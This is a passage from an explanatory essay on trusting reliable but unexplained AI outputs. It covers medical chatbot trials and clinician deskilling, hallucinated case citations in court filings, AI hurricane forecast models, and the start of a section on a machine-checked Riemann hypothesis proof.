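Another remedy is to have the software ask the questions. Symptom checkers typically do this, and Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study in which patients were less uncertain after using one and made more appropriate use of health care. Google has also tested a chatbot that interviewed 98 patients before their appointments at a clinic in Boston. In more than half of the cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose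 patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, but corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interviews improved anyone's care.

### Polish endoscopists without their AI

Doctors who use AI every day may lose some of the knowledge that lets them work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

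Four Polish centres introduced such AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after the introduction. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reports. If the fall is real and AI caused it, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

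Examinations after 2021 were randomly assigned to use AI or not, but doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with AI, and no group of centres went without it over the same period. Anything else that changed around that time could therefore have lowered the rate. Age is an obvious possible cause, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. The researchers allowed for age and sex, and the odds were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But workloads or the reasons for the examinations may have changed too. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), sees several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone.

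Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may still have known how to spot an adenoma but looked less carefully because they had grown used to the AI doing some of the looking. Their attention could return within days if the AI were permanently removed, while a lost skill would take retraining. Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, because they had expected experience to protect doctors there. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, interprets another team's colonoscopy data as a sign that doctors learn from the AI.

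A randomised experiment with programmers gives firmer evidence about cause, though it concerns learning a skill, not losing one. For the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers work with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster at the work. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so that comparison was not randomised. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

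If the same happens in medicine, trainees have more to lose than the experienced doctors in Poland, since they may never acquire the skill. The harm to patients would depend on how often doctors have to work without AI. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 6 percentage points when doctors use it, and habitual use lowers the rate by 6 points when they work without it. A hospital that uses AI in 90% of examinations finds adenomas in about 48 more patients per 1,000 than it did before it had AI, while one that uses it in 30% finds them in 24 fewer.

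That calculation covers only detection. A hospital also needs people who can tell when the AI has started to miss things, and those people are the doctors whose skill is in question. If they can no longer find adenomas reliably themselves, nobody in the hospital can easily measure how many the AI overlooks. Hila's worry about professions that accept correct results instead of understanding them is therefore partly practical.

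### Treatments that nobody could explain

Medical history also provides an argument against requiring an AI to understand what it is doing. Doctors began to use general anaesthetics in the 1840s and lithium for mania in the 1940s, and both helped patients even though researchers still argue about how they work. On this view, a chatbot should be judged as a drug is, by whether people who use it do better than people who don't, rather than by whether it knows anything. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for the drawbacks of relying on unexplained answers, but medicine has relied on such answers for a long time.

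Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many heart attack survivors took drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. A trial later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, and patients on the drugs were more likely to die.

Exam scores resemble the suppressed heartbeats because they usually go with good care but can rise when care does not improve. When it announced Bean and colleagues' results, the University of Oxford (2026) called for chatbots to be tested in the real world before deployment, as new medicines are in trials. Such tests now exist, and they show how misleading an intermediate sign can be.

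In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A doctor examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The doctor later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

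The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54% of the patients. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Judged against laboratory results, the revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections and did not detect significantly more disease.

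Abaluck and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has only the notes can judge whether they are consistent, but cannot tell what the health worker missed. A model working from the same notes has the same limitation, and it can make the record of an incomplete examination more convincing. The health workers could not make up for this, as they followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Giving the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded improved its comments, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

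A trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda Health clinics. About half had GPT-4o in their record system, where it commented automatically on what they entered. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to the same company's clinics, where a very similar tool was associated with more complete notes and fewer errors.

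In the trial, reviewers again judged that clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of other clinicians' patients. After allowing for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 13 prevented to 1 caused. So the trial rules out a large benefit in those two weeks, but not a small one. The AI cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small benefit might be worth having.

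Clinicians, like Bean's participants, often failed to use the AI's good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, and the panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases.

Trials like this can show whether a system helps without settling whether it knows anything, which is a strong point in favour of relying on outcomes. But they are slow. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace reaching 100,000 would take almost two and a half years. Developers replace their models several times in such a period, whereas a drug like lithium stays the same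 throughout a trial. GPT-4o already had stronger successors when the Kenyan results appeared.

Someone has to judge whether a trial result for the old model applies to the new one, or to a rural clinic with different patients. Drug researchers face the same question when they give a medicine to children after testing it on adults, and knowing how the medicine works helps them answer it. A hospital knows less about how a language model works. It can repeat the trial, which may take longer than the model stays in use, or it can use quicker tests, including ones that check whether the model detects that an X-ray is missing.

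## Invented citations in court filings

A court can hold a named person responsible for what a model wrote, whereas a hospital can only estimate how far to trust the model. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a man sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT to look for earlier court decisions that would support his claim. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

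In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He could hardly have held ChatGPT responsible, because nobody can fine it, question it under oath or disbar it.

### What a signature promises

In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. As Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* summarises it, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry". The lawyer therefore vouches both for the law and for having looked into it. A lawyer who copies ten citations from a chatbot without looking any of them up has falsely claimed to have looked into the law, even if all ten are right.

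In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court read an earlier version of the rule as requiring courts to penalise anyone who signs a filing without first making a reasonable inquiry. On that reading, signing a filing with an unchecked citation breaches the rule even if the citation is correct and does no harm. Courts rarely hear about such cases because the other side has no reason to complain about a correct citation.

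Suppose an AI tool gets 999 of 1,000 citations right, and a lawyer who never checks them files briefs with 20 citations each. If the errors are independent, about 98% of the briefs will contain no wrong citation, which may be better than some careful colleagues manage. The lawyer may therefore do well if judged by accuracy, despite neglecting the duty to inquire in every brief. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin writes that anyone who relies on a probabilistic model is "getting lucky", even if it is right 99.9% of the time. He adds that 99.9% might be good enough for most purposes in practice.

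In June 2025, the English High Court considered the conduct of a barrister, still in training, who had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing (*Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey*). She denied using AI for her research and argued that the legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. Her side compared the citations to a tin with the wrong label but the right product inside. The court replied that this "entirely misses the point". A judge needs a correct citation to find the earlier case, read it and decide whether it applies. The barrister had also misstated the law. She wrote that councils must provide housing during a review, but the statute only permits them to.

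The same judgment dealt with a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim who had relied on legal research his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision carried the name of the judge who was about to read it, which suggested to the High Court that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake. The court still referred him to his regulator. It held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, just as they are responsible for the work of a trainee. The lawyer's duty is the same even though a trainee may know a great deal of law and a chatbot none.

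The High Court also disagreed with a tribunal's advice to ask AI tools not to answer when unsure. It did not think this materially reduced the risk. A model that abstains more often may well make fewer errors, but the judge would still need someone to have checked the answers it gives.

Accuracy affects how much checking is reasonable. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes guidance from the American Bar Association that the level of verification "will necessarily depend on" the tool and the task. So a more reliable tool may reduce the checking a lawyer has to do before signing, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result.

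A checkable source gives a court reason to trust that a cited case is genuine, as a 2023 tax case described in an appendix by the High Court shows. Mrs Harber cited nine invented decisions in her appeal against a penalty. She couldn't see that it made any difference, because she thought there must have been real decisions to the same effect. She then asked how the tribunal could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal answered that the authority had provided full copies and that anyone could find the judgments on public websites.

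On Craig's account, people use the word "knower" to identify someone others can rely on. A lawyer's signature serves the same purpose for a judge, but it also gives the lawyer a reason to check the citations. If the lawyer doesn't check them, someone else has to. In the housing case, the council's solicitor searched for the five decisions and then hired a barrister to help.

Courts also consider how lawyers respond after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. But enforcement is uneven. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which one judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations, while the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

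### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin's database had 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it. It now covers dozens of countries, but the United States accounts for most of the cases, partly because its court records are easier to search. Vaquill analysed the October 2026 version, which listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. In Britain, a separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

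The main types of error are invented cases, false quotations from real cases, and misrepresentations of real cases. Stanford CIS also mentions citations of decisions that a higher court has overturned. One filing can contain several types. The entry for *Mata* lists ten invented items, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

With a few exceptions, the database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits fake citations that nobody noticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of just over 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but the true rate must be higher. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

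### Why the count rose and then fell

American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. But the quarterly number worldwide has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter.

Several things affect these numbers, and it helps to write them as a product:

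N = F × h × (1 − v) × d

Here F is the number of filings that people draft with AI, h is the share of those drafts that contain a false citation, and v is the chance that the filer catches it. The chance that a court notices the error and writes about it, and that Charlotin finds the decision, is d. The database gives only N. If people draft eight times as many filings with AI while better models halve h, N quadruples even though nobody has become more careless.

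A Princeton experiment, reported in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), provides evidence about h. It gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were to nonexistent or misnamed cases. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. That was still far below the starting rate, yet cases of lawyers filing invented citations had risen about fiftyfold. Unless these lawyers were using much worse tools, other factors must have outweighed the improvement.

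Greater use of AI is surely one reason for the jump from 14 to 207 cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Better detection is another reason. Charlotin only started collecting cases in April 2025, and older decisions are harder to find, so part of the jump may reflect when the collection began.

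The only evidence that lawyers are checking less comes from individual stories. Mondaq describes a junior lawyer who had a 59-page conversation with an AI tool. The tool repeatedly warned the lawyer to verify its answers, but the lawyer never consulted an authoritative source. In experiments, people check less when they think a system is accurate. Lawyers may do the same, but the database doesn't show how many filers checked their citations and removed the false ones.

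Science offers a cleaner test. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The audit found a sharp rise in nonexistent references, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Better detection can't explain the rise, because the audit covered all the references and not just those that somebody had challenged. In science, then, growing use of language models outweighed any improvement in models and checking up to that point. The same may have been true in law, but researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings to find out.

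Charlotin attributes the recent fall largely to better models and tools. The new figures are early evidence against Liu and colleagues, who predicted in June that the problem would not correct itself as models improved. But recent quarters may still gain cases, because Charlotin has probably added many older decisions since January. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, while Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), published in January, counted only 719.

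The count could also fall because errors have become harder to notice. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which opponents complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer who had filed it removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. A clerk can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that a brief misdescribes it. Charlotin's categories can show whether the mix of errors that courts catch is changing, but not how many subtle errors courts miss.

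### Error rates of current tools

A 2024 test found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. People still quote this finding, but Charlotin calls it foolish to use it against today's much better products. A February 2025 benchmark by the law firm Linklaters is also out of date. The newest models it tested, Gemini and o1, included fictitious cases in 9% of their answers.

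Princeton's more recent figure for GPT-5.1 is 6.57% of citations, though OpenAI has released stronger models since. At that rate, if errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 49% chance of containing at least one false one, compared with 12% at GPT-4o's lowest rate. Real errors probably cluster in certain briefs, so fewer briefs would contain any.

Recent independent error rates for the tools lawyers pay for are hard to find. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Of the cases involving American lawyers that name a tool, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly a third mention a product made for lawyers. These shares depend on how many people use each tool, so they don't show which tool is safest.

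AI can also help check citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and added some faulty case summaries written by models. They let AI agents search legal databases and the web. The table shows how many of the errors GPT-5 found.

| Type of error | What a checker needs | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | A database search | More than 80% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | A database search | More than 80% |
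| Wrong page number | The decision with its official page numbers | 53% |
| Altered quotation | The text of the decision | 95% |
| Case does not support the claim | A careful reading of the decision | 83% |

But only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. For Claude Code, a more recent agent running Opus 4.8, the figure was 76%, though it found only 63% of the errors. Weaker models often treated a real case as invented because it was missing from a free database.

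A brief can pass all five checks and still be wrong about the law. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* gives the example of a system that cites a leading judgment on exclusivity rebates and presents its economic test as compulsory. The judgment is real, but other decisions establish that courts need not apply the test in every case. To notice the error, a lawyer has to know the decisions that the answer left out.

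### Human errors and people without lawyers

Filings written by people contain errors too. The Princeton agent found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs that lawyers wrote before chatbots were available. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give the example of a brief that listed a case's volume number as 216 instead of 276. A reader could still find that case by its name. Invented cases also existed before chatbots. The High Court mentions an English barrister, disbarred in 2008, who went to prison for deliberately having a fake authority put before a court.

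Such fabrications were rare, but lawyers have presumably always stretched what real cases say. A fair comparison would require knowing how often they did so without AI, which the Princeton test can't show because it treated the original briefs as correct.

Most of the people in the database have no lawyer, often because they can't get one, and some courts have said that such people stand to gain the most from AI. Social Science Space uses the same point to argue against bans. The database records cases in which AI use went wrong for these people, but not those in which, say, a tenant used a chatbot to write a sound defence that the court would otherwise never have seen. Without a count of those successes, nobody can say whether AI has helped or harmed people without lawyers overall.

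The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) compares AI to a scam that makes people think they are equipped for court. But the post is about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an invented case despite having legal training. According to the Guardian report it quotes, the case came from an AI answer in a web search.

The duty to check is harder to meet without a lawyer's resources. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, which closely follows the federal rule, covers "an attorney or unrepresented party". It requires an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", so a judge can expect less of someone with no legal training. But Liu and colleagues write that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search and that the free American ones are incomplete. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers courts throughout the country, and one tribunal said that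 checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American tenant with an obscure citation may have to pay for the search or rely on the chatbot's answer without checking it.

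## AI hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is the strongest case for the view that reliability is enough, because everyone can see within days where a hurricane went, whereas a false citation can stay in a court's files for years if nobody looks it up. Some of the most accurate forecasts now come from AI models that learned from past weather, and even their developers can't fully explain why they are so accurate. Unlike language models, they work with pressures, temperatures and wind speeds instead of words, but they raise the same question of how far to trust a source with a good record.

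### Solving equations or learning from past weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and starts from the latest observations. A supercomputer solves the equations for the motion of air and the flow of heat in short time steps up to the day of the forecast. The equations also apply to storms stronger than any on record. But much of what happens in a hurricane's core, such as the growth of individual thunderclouds, is too small for the grid of a global model, so scientists represent it with approximate formulas.

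A learned model starts from similar observations, but its developers give it no equations of motion. During training, it receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the error. To forecast several days ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained its hurricane model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so the company can calculate 1,000 possible futures for each storm. The spread of this set, which forecasters call an ensemble, shows how uncertain the outcome is. The model's data come in squares 28 km wide, which experts had thought far too coarse for predicting a storm's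 strength. Google DeepMind says that fully understanding how the model predicts strength from such coarse data is still "an open research question".

Physics does enter indirectly, because much of the training data is "reanalysis", a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. So part of the learned models' accuracy comes from people who knew the equations, just as what Stella's pupils learned about evolution came originally from biologists.

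### The record so far

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has used AI models in its daily work since late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In August 2026, Google DeepMind published its model's results in *Nature*. For storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, wind strength and how far the winds extended were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares the gain to about ten years of normal progress.

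The model also did well in the 2026 season, when it made its forecasts before anyone could know the outcomes. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports errors up to 6 September in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than every other publicly available model. It also beat the NHC's official track forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts only kept pace with the official ones, and a tool that blends several models and corrects their recent biases did better. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled the figures. He is a co-author of the Nature paper, but others can check his work because the forecasts and the storms' positions are public.

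Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the right location, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). The American and European physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Their track errors were more than double the five-year average.

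In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model across many storms. Franklin's figures contradict this for storm tracks, which Google DeepMind's model has predicted more accurately at most lead times for two seasons. The NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. When a model's track swings back and forth every few hours, forecasters wait to see whether the shift is real. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, Google DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions jumped around far more.

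### Why trust is reasonable here

Within days, forecasters can see from the actual weather whether each forecast was right, even if no one suspected a mistake. A hospital that relies on a chatbot may never find out which patients got bad advice. Forecasters get feedback all season, as did the participants in Shaw and Nave's third study who became better at spotting wrong answers. The public can also compare live and past AI predictions with those of physics-based models on a Google DeepMind website (Google DeepMind, 2025).

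Readers can also use published errors to see which part of a forecast to distrust. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as Google DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than assuming typical values for the season. Reliabilists would recognise the problem of deciding which measure of reliability counts. In August 2026, the centre's developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. They didn't need to settle whether the model understood hurricanes to do this. But the correction so far covers only the centre's single forecast, and Lowry advises caution this season about intensity forecasts from its AI ensemble.

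Forecasters can also compare physics-based models with learned ones. Hogsett points out that the two make different types of error because they use different methods. If they disagree about a storm, forecasters know before landfall that at least one is wrong, a warning that colleagues who all consult the same chatbot don't get.

Finally, people make the decision. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's forecasting operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, and that specialists use their experience to decide which ones best capture a given storm. They also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure.

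When a hurricane forecast is wrong, the people who relied on it find out too late. Checking past forecasts against the actual storms does little to help anyone catch an error in the forecast for an approaching storm. It mainly shows which model to trust next time, and only if the next storm resembles earlier ones.

### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. Nobody can test a model on storms that haven't happened, so the team created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model.

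The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical storm, the stronger the storm. The researchers removed from the training data every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms. They also trained versions with strong storms removed from just one ocean region, and a control version with the same amount of data removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

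| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong storms in one ocean region | In that region, much better than with none anywhere, but usually not as good as with all the data |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the first two versions had Lee reaching Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3. When the researchers started this version's forecasts from storms already stronger than anything in its training data, it predicted that the storms would weaken.

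Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong. This version forecast everyday weather, weaker storms and the tracks of strong storms as well as the others did, so its usual scores would not have revealed the fault. The shortest-path taxi model likewise gave nearly perfect directions when there were no detours.

The results for single regions are more encouraging. A version trained without strong Atlantic storms could still predict that Atlantic storms would become very strong, apparently because it had learned from storms in the Pacific. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the one trained on all the data. A model may therefore be able to forecast a record-breaking Atlantic storm if its training data include a similar storm from the Pacific. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*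 examines the same idea for the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024.

But the version trained without strong tropical storms was still trained on plenty of examples of equally low pressure outside the tropics, and they didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while hurricanes draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can transfer what it has learned only between storms that work in similar ways.

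The researchers tested one model, which is now old, and say that extending their findings to other models is speculation. Google DeepMind trained its model on strong storms from around the world, so it would face the same problem only with a storm unlike any of those.

### Have the models learned any physics?

Michigan Public (2025) wrote that AI models like Google DeepMind's "don't know anything about physics" but focus on history. It is true that nobody gave them the equations, but they could have learned some physical relationships from the data. Sun and colleagues checked for one of these. In a real hurricane, above the lowest layer of air, the inward push from the pressure difference nearly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

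g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. This balance failed within about 200 km of the centre in forecasts from both versions of FourCastNet, even though the version trained on all the data forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. So the missing balance can't by itself explain why the other version failed, and a model can predict a storm's central pressure without getting the physics near the centre right.

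In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) looked at newer models, including one with the same design as Google DeepMind's hurricane model. This model predicted storm location better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. Its strongest winds were still too weak, but stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as consistently as in the reference data (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.88, respectively). Training scored each variable at each place separately, so it did not directly reward the model for matching wind to pressure.

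Chalumeau and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the model has learned a physical mechanism. A model that had only learned which winds usually go with which pressures would show the same correlation, and the two could be distinguished only with a storm outside the usual range. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study in which two AI models tended to make the inner core of storms too large, especially in stronger ones, and produced wind fields that looked realistic but violated "key aspects of atmospheric physics". Even if the storm's track is correct, these errors matter for anyone who uses the wind field to calculate damage or flooding along the coast.

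### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models forecast real record-breaking weather better than AI models did (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). An earlier study, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model, predicted the tracks of tropical storms better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare ones that turned suddenly.

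AI models did better in newer studies. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), two AI models predicted record heat on land better than the European physics-based ensemble and missed far fewer records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast, an older Google DeepMind model, generally outperformed the European centre's main physics-based model on monthly records.

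One likely reason for the conflict is that much of the earlier evidence came from models that give a single forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a record 45°C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 38°C. A single-forecast model trained to minimise the average squared error does best by predicting 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 38 = 39.4°C, so it will miss the record whenever one occurs. A good ensemble of forecasts would show 45°C in about a fifth of them, and officials could prepare for it.

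Comparisons of accuracy also depend on the choice of reference data. In the heat study, the AI models did not always outperform the competing models at the highest temperatures when the researchers checked forecasts against a reanalysis, but they clearly did when the researchers used measurements from weather stations.

These results weaken the claim that learned models can't predict anything unprecedented. But a record temperature in one place has often occurred elsewhere before, so many of these events are closer to a model's training data than Category 5 storms were to the altered FourCastNet's.

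### How much a good record can show

A few seasons can establish that a model predicts ordinary storms well, because there are many forecasts to check. The strongest storms are a different matter. Sun and colleagues' six test years contained only 20 of Category 5. Suppose a model had forecast all 20 well. A model that fails on 14% of such storms would still have about a 5% chance of doing so, since

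0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049

Even a perfect record on 20 storms therefore can't rule out that the model fails on one in seven. Google DeepMind is already testing a newer version, which may not make the same mistakes. And no model has a record on a kind of storm that has never occurred.

Knowledge of the physics helps here because the equations give forecasters a reason to expect sensible results even for storms unlike those on record. But they don't guarantee such results. The approximate formulas for clouds may not hold in an extreme storm, and physics-based models can go badly wrong even on storms within the usual range, as they did with Isaias. For Hurricane Melissa in 2025, the main American model's five-day track errors averaged more than 500 miles because it kept predicting a turn out to sea that didn't happen, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. Google DeepMind's model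 helped the NHC predict that Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

Experiments like the one by Sun and colleagues can provide some of the missing evidence before a disaster happens. Developers could train a copy of each new model without the strongest storms and measure how well it predicts them. If the copy failed, forecasters would know to give more weight to physics-based models when a storm began to exceed anything in the training data.

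## Mathematical proofs that are certain but not yet understood

A valid proof guarantees that a theorem holds in every case it covers, including cases nobody has looked at, whereas a weather model's good record can't guarantee how it will handle the next extreme hurricane. Once a computer has checked the proof, the error rate e is practically zero, and the undetected error rate can't be higher than e. So if understanding the theorem still matters, the main reason can't be that it protects people from false answers.

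On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis forward in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, called trivial zeros, all the points where this function equals zero lie on one line in the plane of complex numbers, the line with real part 1/2. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. In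 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out what that means in figures. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

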